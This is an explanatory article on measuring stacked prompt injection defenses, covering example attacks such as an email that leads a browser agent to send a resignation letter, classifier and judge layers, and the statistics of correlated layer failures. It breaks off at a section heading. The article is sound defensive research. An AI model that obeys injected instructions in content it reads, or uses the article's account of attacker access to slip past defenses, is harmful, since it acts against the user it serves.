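# Measuring the end-to-end robustness of a stacked prompt injection defense

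## What is a stacked prompt injection defense, and what does a robustness figure for it claim?

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker hides instructions in material the model reads while working for someone else, such as an email, a shared document, a web page or a calendar invitation. The model receives this material in the same stream of text as the developer's instructions and the user's request, and nothing in that stream reliably separates instructions from other content. The harm depends on what the software can do. A chatbot that only writes replies can mislead its user, while an *agent*, which calls tools to send mail, make payments or change files, can act on the attacker's behalf.

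No single protection stops every such attack, so developers put several imperfect ones around the same application. This is a *stacked defense*, and each protection is a *layer*. Safety engineers have long called the idea defense in depth, or the Swiss cheese model, in which every slice has holes and one hopes the holes do not line up. Developers and their customers would like one number for how well the whole stack resists attacks.

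OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a good example of the attack, aimed at the agent in the company's web browser. The attacker sends the user an email whose text directs the agent to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asks the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent comes across the email, treats its text as an instruction, and sends the resignation letter instead. This was a demonstration of an attack that OpenAI's own automated attacker had found, and the company then trained the agent against it.

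Outsiders find such attacks too. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an email that security researchers reported in 2025. The email posed as a follow-up about restructuring paperwork and tried to obtain an employee's name and address. In testing, it worked half the time with one particular user request. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models in simulated tasks such as sorting a user's mail. They succeeded 8,648 times, including at least once against every model.

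### One email, four layers

Stacks differ from product to product. *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes four kinds of defense that protect Gemini in Gmail and Docs: fixed rules, trained classifiers, prompted language models, and hardening of the main model itself. Other developers use much the same kinds. The resignation email would reach these defenses in roughly the following order.

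An *input classifier* is a separate model that labels incoming content as malicious or harmless. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) describes classifiers that drop the harmful emails from a Gemini query and leave the rest in. If the classifier flags the resignation email, the agent never acts on it and the attack fails. OpenAI has little confidence in this layer alone, because a well-developed injection reads like ordinary office mail, and spotting one becomes about as hard as spotting a lie, often without the necessary context.

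If the email gets past the classifier, it reaches a model that its developer has trained, using earlier attacks, to ignore embedded instructions. Google also surrounds the content with reminders to keep to the user's task. If the training works, the agent reads the email, writes the out-of-office reply, and does nothing else.

If it does not hold and the agent proposes to send the letter, a *judge of proposed actions* checks the proposal. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes the judge in the Chrome browser, a separate model called the User Alignment Critic that compares each action with the user's stated goal and can veto it. Google designed the critic to receive only metadata about the action and none of the raw web content, so an attacker cannot address it directly. The critic would probably veto the letter, because writing to the chief executive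 is a poor match for a request about an out-of-office reply. After a veto, the critic sends feedback to the planning model, which then tries another plan.

Fixed rules and permission limits come last. They are ordinary code and settings that always give the same result for the same input. Chrome limits the agent to sites relevant to the task, lets the model generate only known public web addresses, and makes the agent ask before it opens certain sensitive sites. The agent should also pause before it sends a message, though some of those pauses depend on a model's judgment rather than a rule. A confirmation box would show the resignation letter to the user, who could see at once that it is wrong, provided they read it.

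The attack works only if all four layers miss it, and even then it can fail elsewhere in the system. In *LLMail-Inject*, Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues (2025) ran a public contest against a simulated email assistant. They counted a submission as successful only if the assistant's search retrieved the email, the defenses let it through, and the assistant called the mail tool with the right recipient and text. Some configurations ran all the defenses at once.

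### What the numbers count

A layer's *bypass rate* is the share of attacks in a stated set that it fails to stop. The *joint bypass rate* is the share that gets past every layer. The *attack success rate* (ASR) is the share of tries in which the attacker reaches the goal, so it depends on what counts as a try.

If a test makes 100 attempts at each of ten scenarios, such as ten different inboxes with a harmful goal for each, and 20 of the 1,000 attempts succeed, the ASR per attempt is 2%. The attacker could have broken just one scenario, with all 20 successes on the same inbox, or all ten, with two successes on each. The *ASR at k attempts* is the share of scenarios broken at least once within the first k attempts, and it can only stay level or rise as k grows.

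The denominator can also vary within a single experiment. Dziemian and colleagues let participants try an attack and see what the agent did before submitting it for judging. The 8,648 successes were 3.2% of the 271,588 attempts and 12.8% of the 67,634 submissions. Abdelnabi and colleagues distrust the raw success rate in a contest because it depends on where the teams chose to spend their effort. They also report a team success rate, which is the share of teams attempting a configuration that eventually solved it.

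The evaluation also needs a *grader*, a person or program that decides whether the attacker reached the goal. For an email agent, the grader can be a few lines of code that check the tool call and its arguments. In most of their scenarios, Dziemian and colleagues also had a language model score the agent's final reply, and they counted an attack as failed if the reply revealed the manipulation. Under that rule, an agent that sends a resignation letter on the user's behalf and then mentions it in the reply counts as having resisted the attack. The rule makes sense for a study of hidden attacks, but it would overstate the robustness of a product whose users care whether the letter was sent.

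A robustness figure also depends on which attacks the test uses. A *static test* uses the same fixed set of attacks whatever the defense, while an *adaptive attack* is designed or optimized against the particular defense under test. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) object that researchers mostly evaluate defenses on old attack strings, or with generic search programs on small budgets. They apply a standard from computer security, which assumes that the attacker knows the design and has plenty of computing power. Developers often build defenses around known attacks, so a good score on those attacks may show little more than that the defense was built for them. In the adaptive test in *PIPES* (2026), the attacking program starts afresh against each defense. After each failure, it receives reasoning feedback from the agent and the active defense, rewrites its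 text, and tries again.

An *end-to-end test* runs attacks against the assembled pipeline as deployed and counts only those that reach their goal. Gavish describes a version in which Google simulates attacks on Gmail, Docs and other applications with and without a given defense, to measure what that defense contributes. An end-to-end test need not be adaptive. Replaying last year's malicious emails against the full product, for example, is static. An adaptive test may also cover only part of the stack, as when a tester keeps searching for text that fools one classifier in isolation.

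These rates mean little without the false refusal rate, since a layer that blocks everything has a bypass rate of zero. A *false refusal* is a harmless request that the stack blocks or the model declines. Adding layers can make false refusals more common because, as Yang (2026) notes in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, a stack misses an attack only if every layer misses it, while any one layer can raise a false alarm. Three layers that each block 2% of harmless requests can together block up to 6%. Researchers therefore fix the false refusal rate before they compare defenses, but at quite different levels. Abdelnabi and colleagues set each of their classifiers below 5% on calibration data. In *STACK*, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) studied pipelines that guard a chatbot against harmful requests and set theirs at 15%. This favored the defense, and they admitted that it is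 impractically high for most applications.

### What the attacker gets to see

Two properly run tests of the same stack can produce very different numbers because the attackers had different access. McKenzie and colleagues first consider whether the attacker can query the layers separately. Some model providers have offered their moderation filter as a separate service, which lets an attacker work on that filter alone. With less access, the attacker can query only the whole pipeline but learns which layer blocked each attempt. McKenzie and colleagues judged in 2025 that attackers could learn this from Anthropic's interface for Claude Opus 4. With the least access, the attacker learns only that an attempt was blocked.

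Knowing which layer blocked an attack helps the attacker a lot. If they learn that the input classifier stopped an email, for example, they don't have to guess whether to disguise the text better or make it more persuasive. In the setting of *FORK* (2026), the attacker reads the defense's public refusal messages, and a message that helps the agent finish its legitimate job may also reveal which value, source or route triggered the block.

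Someone who attacks by email usually sees less than this. Gemini shows one notice when it blocks a whole request and another when it only leaves out some suspicious messages, but the notices go to the user, not the attacker. Participants in the LLMail-Inject contest could not see what the assistant wrote, but the organizers told them how the defenses worked and which objectives each submission had met.

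An attacker can, however, open an account on the same product and send test emails to it, failing in private as often as necessary. McKenzie and colleagues consider a weaker form of this rehearsal, in which the attacker has full access to a stand-in pipeline and can only send finished attacks to the real one. OpenAI gives its in-house attacker a simulator that returns the victim agent's complete reasoning and actions for each candidate injection, which is stronger access than any outsider has. A single test can also give attackers more access than real attackers have in some respects and less in others. The competitors in Dziemian and colleagues' test saw the whole conversation before the point of injection and knew the exact action to trigger, which real attackers seldom do, but they could not follow up over several turns.

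### Jailbreaks and prompt injections

Much of the direct evidence about stacked defenses comes from research on *jailbreaks*, where the user is the attacker. A jailbreaker makes a request that the developer forbids, worded to get an answer anyway. In a prompt injection, the user is the victim. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* attributes the attack to a third party, neither the user nor the AI, who acts through outside content. Google calls prompt injection through email *indirect* to distinguish it from malicious commands entered directly into the prompt.

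The difference between jailbreaks and injections affects how each is measured. A jailbreaker reads every reply and can adjust at once, while someone who sends an injection by email may get no response. A successful jailbreak produces harmful text, which is usually graded by another language model that makes errors of its own. A successful injection often produces a tool call that code can check.

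Defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injection consist largely of the same parts, and researchers attack them with the same tools. Nasr and colleagues attacked both kinds with one general procedure, which tries a text, scores the result, revises the text and repeats. McKenzie and colleagues experimented with jailbreaks, but they point out that developers may use the same layered pipelines against prompt injection. Their results are good evidence about how layers behave together, but the percentages are specific to their experimental setting and should not be expected to hold for an email assistant.

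### Three layers at 10%

Suppose a developer tests three layers one at a time and finds that each misses 10% of attacks. The usual estimate of the stack's miss rate is the product of the three rates, 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001, or 0.1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the general form. If layer *i* misses an attack with probability *m*ᵢ and the layers fail independently, the probability that the attack succeeds is the product of all the *m*ᵢ. Yang applies this to two layers that check an agent's actions. Fixed rules that miss 13.4% of dangerous actions and a model acting as judge that misses 10.5% should together miss about 1.4%.

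Defense proposals use this arithmetic, which is appealing because a layer is easy to test alone and each new one seems to cut the risk tenfold. *CivicShield* (2026), a design for government chatbots, multiplies bypass rates estimated from the literature, but warns that several of its layers probably fail together. The 0.1% holds only if the layers' misses are unrelated. If the same emails fool the classifier, the trained model and the judge, the stack misses 10%, no better than one layer.

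According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), a deployer wants to know the attack success rate that remains with the whole stack in place. There are two ways to estimate it. A *composition estimate* calculates the joint bypass rate from separate measurements of each layer, either by plain multiplication or with a correction for attacks that several layers miss. In an *end-to-end test*, an adaptive adversary attacks the finished product with stated access and a stated budget, and the tester counts how often the attacks succeed. An end-to-end test takes more work, since observing a success rate of one in a thousand requires thousands of attempts, and its result depends on how good the attackers were.

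## What does multiplying the layers' bypass rates assume?

Suppose an attack email has to get past two layers, an input classifier and then a judge of proposed actions, and each layer misses 10% of the attacks in a test set of 1,000. The classifier misses 100. The judge's 10% miss rate doesn't determine how many of those 100 also get past the judge, because the tester measured that rate on all 1,000 attacks. Those 100 were worded well enough to fool the classifier, so they may also be better than average at fooling the judge.

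Multiplying the layers' separately measured bypass rates assumes that attacks that get past the earlier layers are as likely as attacks in general to get past the next one. By the chain rule of probability, the exact joint bypass rate for any fixed set of attacks is the first layer's rate times the second layer's rate on the attacks that got past the first. A third layer adds another factor, its rate on the attacks that got past the first two. Multiplying separately measured rates instead uses each layer's rate on all attacks.

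Multiplying the rates also assumes that they were measured on the same set of attacks. If the classifier's 10% comes from a vendor's collection of old injection strings and the judge's 10% from simulated office tasks, the product does not describe any real stream of emails. According to *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, estimates that combine rates measured on different attacks can be too optimistic by an amount that nobody can bound.

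### How far off the product can be

For two layers, the error depends on the two rates and on the failure correlation, phi (φ). Score each attack 1 if a layer misses it and 0 if the layer stops it, and φ is the ordinary correlation between the two layers' scores. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the layers miss exactly the same attacks. If the layers' bypass rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, then

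joint bypass rate = *p*₁*p*₂ + φ × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) × *p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The term before the plus sign is the product of the two bypass rates, and multiplying the rates leaves out the term after it. When both layers miss 10% of attacks, the square root is 0.09, so the joint bypass rate is 1% plus φ times 9%.

| φ | Joint bypass rate | Judge's miss rate on attacks that passed the classifier |
|---|---|---|
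| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 46% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

A weak correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the rate. The relative error grows as the layers get better. Two layers that each miss 1% would together miss 0.01% if their misses were independent, but at φ = 0.4 they miss about 0.41%, roughly forty times as much.

Whatever the correlation, the joint rate can't exceed the smaller of the two bypass rates, since every attack that gets past the stack also gets past its best layer. It also can't fall below *p*₁ + *p*₂ − 1 or zero, whichever is larger. Two weak layers that miss 70% and 60% of attacks must share misses on at least 30% of attacks, because their miss rates add up to 130%. The correlation can be negative when one layer tends to catch what the other misses. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks, with no misses in common, have a φ of about −0.11 and a joint rate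 of zero.

Values of φ are hard to compare across pairs of layers, because φ can reach 1 only if both layers have the same bypass rate. Yang gives the maximum for unequal rates, which is about 0.27 for a layer that misses 3% of attacks and another that misses 30%. At that value, the weaker layer misses everything the stronger one misses and adds nothing to the stack. Between two layers that each miss 10%, the same φ would leave a joint bypass rate of about 3.4%, so the second layer would still stop about two thirds of the attacks that get past the first.

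With three layers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the stack's bypass rate. If each layer misses 10% of attacks and every pair is uncorrelated, each pair jointly misses 1%. Multiplying the three rates gives 0.1%, but the true rate could be anything from zero to 1%, depending on how much the pairs' shared misses overlap.

### Layers can fail together without sharing anything

Layers can fail together even when they have nothing in common, such as a model or training data. Software engineers found this with separately written programs in the 1980s. To make software safe enough for aircraft and nuclear reactors, some of them proposed *N-version programming*, in which several teams separately write a program to the same specification, the programs run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The expected gain depended on the programs failing independently.

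Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out what independence would require. They measured the difficulty *d* of each input as the proportion of programmers whose program would fail on it. If two programmers are chosen separately, the chance that both their programs fail on that input is *d*², so the joint failure rate over the whole stream of inputs is the average of *d*². Multiplying the two programs' overall failure rates instead gives the square of the average *d*, which is too low by the variance of *d*. Even when separate teams write the programs, multiplication is therefore correct only if all inputs are equally difficult. Eckhardt and Lee also doubted that a single correlation coefficient could capture this dependence, because the chance of failing together varies from input to input.

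Suppose a defense has two layers and 90% of attack emails are crude. Each layer misses 1% of the crude emails and 91% of the other 10%, which are well written. Within each group, the layers' misses are independent. Each layer's overall bypass rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 91% = 10%, so multiplication predicts a joint rate of 1%. The true joint rate is 0.9 × 0.01% + 0.1 × 82.8%, or about 8.3%. The correlation (φ) between the layers' misses is 0.81, even though the layers may have no code, model or training data in common.

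Adding a third layer with the same profile to this stack would reduce the joint bypass rate only to 7.5%, not to the 0.1% that multiplying the layers' rates gives. With ten such layers in total, the rate would still be 3.9%, because each new layer stops only 9% of the well-written emails that remain.

The size of the error depends on how much the emails vary in difficulty. If each layer missed 5% of one half of the emails and 15% of the other half, the overall rates would again be 10% and the joint rate would be 1.25%, so multiplication would be a fair approximation. The average bypass rates are the same in both cases, so a tester with only those averages can't tell which case applies.

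In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested the independence assumption on real programs. Students at two universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The instructors told them not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass an acceptance test of 200 random cases. The cases differed between programs because a common set would have filtered out the faults that the programs shared. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

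Six of the 27 programs never failed, and the rest were right on more than 99% of cases. But several programs failed on the same case far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some cases eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed on 1% of cases, independent failures would have given a chance of less than one in 5,000 of seeing even one case where eight failed in a million tests. Knight and Leveson had suspected that people make similar mistakes on the hard parts of a problem, such as boundary conditions. When they asked the students which parts had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

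The 27 programs in this experiment all attempted the same job, but the layers of a prompt injection stack do different jobs, which favors the stack. A classifier reads incoming text and a judge compares an action with the user's request, so an email that is hard for the classifier may be easy for the judge. Littlewood and Miller extended the theory in 1989 to cover versions developed by deliberately different methods. In their model, the joint rate minus the product of the individual rates is the covariance of the two difficulties. If what is hard for one method tends to be easy for the other, the covariance is negative and the joint rate is lower than the product.

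Improving one layer can also change how much the attacks it misses overlap with those another layer misses. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines a trade-off in debugging, where testing makes each version more reliable but may leave the versions less diverse. Something similar could happen if a developer trains a stack's classifier and judge on the same set of discovered attacks. Both bypass rates would fall, but the attacks that still got through would tend to be ones that neither layer had learned to stop.

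### When an opponent chooses the inputs

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that inputs arrive independently from a fixed distribution. This is reasonable for flight software, whose inputs come from sensors and physical conditions that do not react to the program. The joint failure rate may exceed the product of the individual rates, but an engineer can measure it by sampling enough inputs from ordinary use.

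In the example above, an attacker who learns what the hard emails look like can send only those. Each layer then misses 91% instead of 10%, and the stack fails 83% of the time. Multiplication happens to give the right answer here, since 91% × 91% is 83%. The error comes from the 10% rates, which are averages over a mixture made up mostly of emails this attacker would never send. Correcting for φ raises the estimate from 1% to 8.3%, which is the right joint rate for the mixture but only a tenth of what the attacker achieves.

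The average bypass rate over a test set is therefore not an upper bound on how often a determined attacker can succeed. But 8.3% is a sensible forecast for a less determined attacker, such as a criminal who sends a thousand companies the same kinds of emails as the test set, in the same proportions, and never revises them.

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* recounts that Littlewood and Strigini extended the theory of redundancy to security in 2004, treating the adversary as the common cause of failure. The paper explains that reliability models work for an unknown stream of inputs as long as it is fixed. In security, however, the inputs are chosen by an opponent who can see what the layers share. The correlation between the layers' failures therefore depends on the attacker, and an estimate made with one attacker may not hold for a better one. The paper advises reporting the attacker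 alongside the estimate.

### Three quantities that sound alike

Testers who report that two layers "fail together" under attack can mean quite different things. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* distinguishes three quantities. It defines them for jailbreaks, but they also apply to injection.

Two layers have *goal-level overlap* when an attacker can reach the same goals past each layer, using a different text for each. A tester picks a goal, such as making the agent send a resignation letter, and searches for an email that gets past the classifier. The tester then searches from scratch for an email that gets past the judge. If both searches succeed, the two layers are vulnerable on the same goal.

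*Input-level overlap* is whether the layers miss the same text. The tester shows one finished email to both layers and records whether each one misses it. The formula with φ applies to this kind of overlap because it requires a yes-or-no result from each layer for the same input.

The *end-to-end rate* is what an end-to-end test measures when the attacker searches for emails that get past every layer at once.

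Goal-level overlap can be complete even when input-level overlap is zero. Suppose a tester has ten goals and, for each one, finds an email that passes the classifier and another that passes the judge. Goal-level overlap is then complete. But the emails that pass the classifier may be bland ones whose proposed actions the judge vetoes, while the emails that pass the judge may be persuasive ones that the classifier flags. In that case, no email passes both layers.

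The mismatch can also go the other way. Suppose the search against the classifier succeeds on goals one to five and the search against the judge succeeds on goals six to ten. The two layers have no breached goal in common, yet all ten emails might get past both layers if anyone tried them. A search with some randomness can easily produce this result, since running it twice will not break exactly the same goals.

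Input-level overlap doesn't limit the end-to-end rate either, because it covers only existing emails, and an attacker who works on the assembled stack can write new ones. The layers also change each other's inputs. If one layer rewrites the email or adds a warning to it, the next layer receives text that wasn't in its standalone test. In Chrome, each veto by the critic prompts a new plan, which changes the next action the critic has to check. These interactions can strengthen or weaken the stack. The stack may also be stronger than the goal-level results suggest, because one email that gets past all the layers is much harder to find than a separate email for each layer. When the researchers attacked assembled jailbreak defenses, though, the bypass rates estimated from single layers were too low in every comparison with enough data to tell.

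These quantities are easy to confuse. The researchers admit that an earlier version of their work measured goal-level overlap but described it as defenses that "fail on the same inputs", although the inputs differed by construction.

### The case for multiplying

Multiplying failure rates assumes that the failures are independent. Eckhardt and Lee call this a widely used and often successful assumption for hardware, because components mostly fail from their own wear rather than a shared design fault. But Knight and Leveson mention an aircraft that crashed after one vibration affected all three parts of a triply redundant system.

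Software engineers also hoped to get reliability cheaply, by combining several versions of a program. If the versions' failure probabilities multiply, no single version has to be very good. Knight and Leveson report a suggestion that elaborate development procedures would become unnecessary and that hobbyists could supply the programs by mail order. Stacked defenses raise a similar hope, that several mediocre filters might together match one excellent filter that nobody knows how to build.

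For language models, the usual argument for independence is that the layers work differently. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* cites Verma and colleagues (2025), who recommend stacking because the mistakes of different defenses are probably uncorrelated. This is plausible for some pairs. There is little reason to expect a rule that matches patterns in a command to miss the same cases as a model that weighs the command's meaning, and the pair for which Yang's multiplication predicted 1.4% jointly missed 1.3% of a fixed set of dangerous actions. But two language models acting as judges jointly missed 5.2%, against a predicted 1.1%. Nobody adapted the actions to the defenses, so even the first result is weak evidence of how a pair would perform against an attacker who does.

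An extra layer can still help when the layers' failures are correlated. If two layers each miss 10% of attacks and their failures have a φ of 0.4, together they let through 4.6%, less than half of what one layer misses. On a fixed set of attacks, adding a filter reduces the joint bypass rate whenever it stops anything the others missed. The product of the layers' bypass rates is a reasonable best case when their failures are unrelated or positively correlated, but presenting it as a forecast is misleading.

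### CivicShield's calculation and its correction

*CivicShield*, the design for government chatbots, shows the full calculation and an attempt to correct it. Its example is a crescendo attack, in which a user starts with harmless questions and escalates over many turns. Four of the design's seven layers should catch it. Their estimated bypass rates are 30% for a filter that judges the meaning of messages, 15% for a tracker that adds up risk over the conversation, 20% for an anomaly detector, and 5% for human reviewers. Multiplying these rates gives a combined bypass rate of 0.045%.

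The designer then questions this figure, because the three automated layers all depend on understanding language and may fail together. The proposed correction blends the product with the bypass rate of the worst layer:

corrected rate = product^(1 − ρ) × worst layer's rate^ρ

The correlation ρ ranges from 0 (fully independent) to 1 (completely correlated). The published attack success rates are 0.8% at ρ = 0.3, 3.5% at ρ = 0.5 and 8.2% at ρ = 0.7. The designer concludes from these that layering cuts attack success roughly tenfold even under pessimistic assumptions.

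The published results don't follow from the formula, which gives 0.32%, 1.2% and 4.3% when the weakest layer's rate is 30%. If the four bypass rates are correct, the published 8.2% is also impossible, because the stack can't miss more attacks than its best layer, which misses 5%. The formula can exceed this limit because it approaches the weakest layer's rate as ρ rises, reaching 30% at ρ = 1.

In that example the correction overestimates the bypass rate, but in others it gives too low a figure. Two layers that each miss 10% of attacks are a fair test because the formula is correct at both extremes, giving 1% at ρ = 0 and 10% at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.4 it gives 2.5%, but the true figure is 4.6% if ρ is the ordinary failure correlation. The designer calls the formula a heuristic, and nothing about how layers fail justifies the values it gives between the extremes.

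*CivicShield* also claims a mathematical ceiling on the joint rate. It uses *feature overlap*, a number from 0 to 1 for how much of the same information two layers extract from an input. The ceiling is the product of the layers' bypass rates multiplied by an exponential. The exponent is the sum, over all pairs of layers, of the overlap times the square root from the exact formula. This ceiling fails for two identical layers that each miss 10% of attacks, because they miss the same 10% and the joint rate is therefore 10%, well above the claimed ceiling of 1.1%.

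The exact formula adds the square-root term to the product, while the ceiling only uses it to scale the product up. For two 10% layers with φ = 1, the exact formula adds nine percentage points to the 1% product, while the ceiling raises it to about 1.1%. For any two layers, the ceiling is at most 28% above the product, even if one layer is a copy of the other. In the four-layer example, the ceiling stays below 0.1% at full overlap, so it is lower than every corrected rate in the designer's own table, which start at 0.8%.

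Techniques from different fields can still use the same evidence. *CivicShield*'s designer expects overlap to be low because the layers come from different fields, including network security, aviation safety and the study of immune systems. But the prototype includes an anomaly detector modeled on immune systems, and five of its six measurements derive from the same numerical representations of messages that the meaning filter uses.

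The prototype's results fit that concern. On 416 harmful requests from HarmBench, a public set of test cases, the meaning filter missed 29.1% and the anomaly detector missed 83.2%. The product is 24%, but the whole prototype missed 28.8%, barely better than the filter alone. On 20 hybrid attacks, which combine several techniques, four simulated layers missed 40%, 30%, 20% and 30%. The product is 0.7%, but the actual miss rate was 10%, or two attacks. With so few attacks, the 95% interval runs from 3% to 30%, but even its lower end is about four times the product. Some of this dependence between layers is artificial, because the designer programmed the risk tracker to respond more weakly when the meaning filter detects little wrong. The tests also used fixed inputs, with no attacker adapting to the layers.

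The chain rule shows a simpler problem with the original 0.045%. The human reviewers' 5% miss rate applies only to cases that reach them, and in this design the automated layers select most of those cases. If an attack gets past the meaning filter, the risk tracker and the anomaly detector without raising an alarm, usually nobody reviews it. The reviewers' miss rate on those attacks is close to 100%, unless the topic itself requires human approval. Without the reviewers, the product is 0.9%, twenty times the published figure.

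The designer compares these results with success rates above 90% for attacks on single defenses. Nasr and colleagues measured those rates using attacks adapted to each defense, while the 15% to 30% bypass rates assigned to the automated layers are estimates that no adaptive attacker has tested. If each of the three automated layers let through 90% of attacks, the same multiplication would give a combined bypass rate of 73%.

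## Do real layers fail together, and how is that estimated?

*CivicShield* had to rely on a guess about how strongly the layers' failures were correlated. A developer who already has the layers can measure the correlation by running every layer on every attack in one test set and recording a 1 for each miss and a 0 for each catch. The results form a *miss table* with one row per attack and one column per layer. The joint bypass rate of any combination of layers is the share of rows in which all of them have a 1.

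To measure whether layers fail together, a tester has to run them side by side. In a live product, an email that the input classifier drops never reaches the judge of proposed actions, so nobody can tell from the product's logs whether the judge would have stopped it. The tester therefore lets the email through anyway and records the judge's verdict on whatever the agent proposes next.

Yang built a miss table for layers that check an agent's proposed actions. It covers 560 actions that the layers ought to block. Two of its columns belong to Anthropic's models Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, acting as judges. Each missed 59 actions, or 10.5%, and their misses overlapped like this:

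| | Opus missed | Opus caught | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku missed | 29 | 30 | 59 |
| Haiku caught | 30 | 471 | 501 |
| Total | 59 | 501 | 560 |

If the two judges failed independently, they would share about six misses, which is 10.5% of 59. They shared 29. The failure correlation comes from the four inner cells and the totals:

φ = (29 × 471 − 30 × 30) / √(59 × 501 × 59 × 501) = 0.43

The highest φ that two layers can reach depends on their bypass rates. If *p*₁ is the lower rate and *p*₂ the higher,

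maximum φ = √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₂) / (*p*₂(1 − *p*₁)))

OpenAI's GPT-5.5, another of the judges, missed only 8 of the 560 actions, counting those it referred to a human as caught. Claude Sonnet missed 95. The two models had five misses in common, where independence predicts one or two. Their φ of 0.15 looks weak, but φ can't exceed 0.27 at these two miss rates. Dividing φ by its maximum gives 0.55, a fairer figure for comparison with other pairs.

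These estimates rest on small numbers of shared misses, so they need intervals. An exact binomial interval for the joint rate treats the 560 actions as independent trials. For Haiku and Opus, 29 shared misses give a 95% interval of about 3.5% to a little over 7%. The *bootstrap* works for both the joint rate and φ. Thousands of times, it draws 560 actions from the original set, allowing repeats, and recomputes the statistic to see how much it varies. Both methods treat the actions as a random sample from a larger stream, so neither interval accounts for an attacker who chooses the actions.

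### Counting equivalent layers

Because φ describes only two layers at a time, Yang also expresses the joint rate of a whole stack as a number of *multiplication-equivalent layers*. This is how many independent layers would let through the same share of attacks, if each had a bypass rate equal to the geometric mean of the real ones. For two layers, the geometric mean is √(*p*₁*p*₂). The formula is

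equivalent layers = ln(joint bypass rate) / ln(geometric mean of the layers' bypass rates)

For Haiku and Opus, this is ln(0.0518) / ln(0.1054), or about 1.3, so the two judges together protect about as well as 1.3 independent ones. If their misses were independent, the ratio would be 2.

The lowest possible value, or floor, is 1 only if the layers have equal bypass rates. At worst, the stack misses everything that its best layer misses, so the floor is ln(best layer's rate) / ln(geometric mean). In the earlier example, one layer misses 3% and the other misses 30%, so the geometric mean is 9.5% and the floor is 1.49. That stack would count as about one and a half layers even if the weaker layer caught nothing that the stronger one missed. Yang therefore reports the floor beside each figure, along with a rescaled version that runs from 0 at the floor to 1 at independence.

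The count also doesn't measure how good the layers are. Two layers that fail independently and each miss 90% of attacks count as two full layers, even though together they let through 81%.

Engineers who build safety equipment with redundant channels use a different number, the *beta factor*. Yang describes it as the probability that a common cause that disables one channel also disables the others. The closest figure in the miss table is the share of one judge's misses that the other judge also makes. For Haiku and Opus, this is 29 of 59, or 49%, though it includes a few misses shared by coincidence, which a true beta factor would leave out.

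Lower beta is better, unlike the count of equivalent layers, and beta doesn't convert directly into that count. But it does explain why adding similar layers soon stops helping, since a failure with a common cause gets through however many layers there are. When Yang added Sonnet as a third judge, it caught only 3 of the 29 actions that Haiku and Opus had both missed. Multiplying the three judges' bypass rates gives a joint rate of 0.2%, but the actual rate was 4.6%.

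### Fixed rules and model judges

Yang's full set has 1,119 actions, such as shell commands and cloud operations. The layers should block 560 of them, 379 are harmless, and 180 deserve only a warning. The stack has one layer of 174 fixed rules, each looking for a pattern in the action's text, and four judges: GPT-5.5, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. The test assumes that an attacker already controls the agent, so it covers only the layers that would check the resignation email's final step. The actions are prepared test cases that no attacker adapted to the layers.

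The table gives five of the ten possible pairs of layers.

| Pair | Misses of each | Shared misses if independent | Actual shared misses | φ | Maximum φ | Equivalent layers | Floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules, Opus | 75, 59 | 8 | 7 | −0.02 | 0.87 | 2.06 | 1.06 |
| Rules, Sonnet | 75, 95 | 13 | 10 | −0.04 | 0.87 | 2.13 | 1.06 |
| Haiku, Opus | 59, 59 | 6 | 29 | 0.43 | 1.00 | 1.32 | 1.00 |
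| Opus, Sonnet | 59, 95 | 10 | 49 | 0.60 | 0.76 | 1.21 | 1.12 |
| GPT-5.5, Sonnet | 8, 95 | 1 | 5 | 0.15 | 0.27 | 1.57 | 1.41 |

The rules and Opus together missed 7 actions, or 1.3%, compared with the 1.4% predicted by multiplying their individual miss rates. Results were similar for all four pairings of the rules with a judge, which had 1.80 to 2.13 equivalent layers and no significant correlation. All six pairs of judges were significantly correlated and had 1.21 to 1.57 equivalent layers. Counting actions referred to a human as misses changes several of these figures, but the two groups remain distinct.

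Using judges from different companies didn't help much. Yang ran a DeepSeek model as a fifth judge on two of the three collections of actions. Pairing it with each of the other four judges gave 1.31 to 1.43 equivalent layers, compared with 1.21 to 1.32 for pairs of Anthropic models.

The pattern of overlap between layers was more stable than their individual miss rates. Yang's request for Opus 5 went to the older Opus 4.8 in 50 of 112 batches, so the Opus column mixes two models, but φ with the rules was close to zero for both (0.05 and −0.07). In a later run with fixed model versions, Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 actions, whereas Sonnet 5 had missed 95. The rule pairs and the judge pairs still differed in the same way as before. Updating a judge is therefore likely to change its miss rate, perhaps by a lot, but its overlap with the other judges is likely to stay substantial.

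It makes sense that a text pattern and a language model fail on different actions, but Yang tested only these two mechanisms, which are at opposite extremes. No one has measured where a trained classifier, the usual first layer against prompt injection, would fall between them.

### How far Yang's result carries

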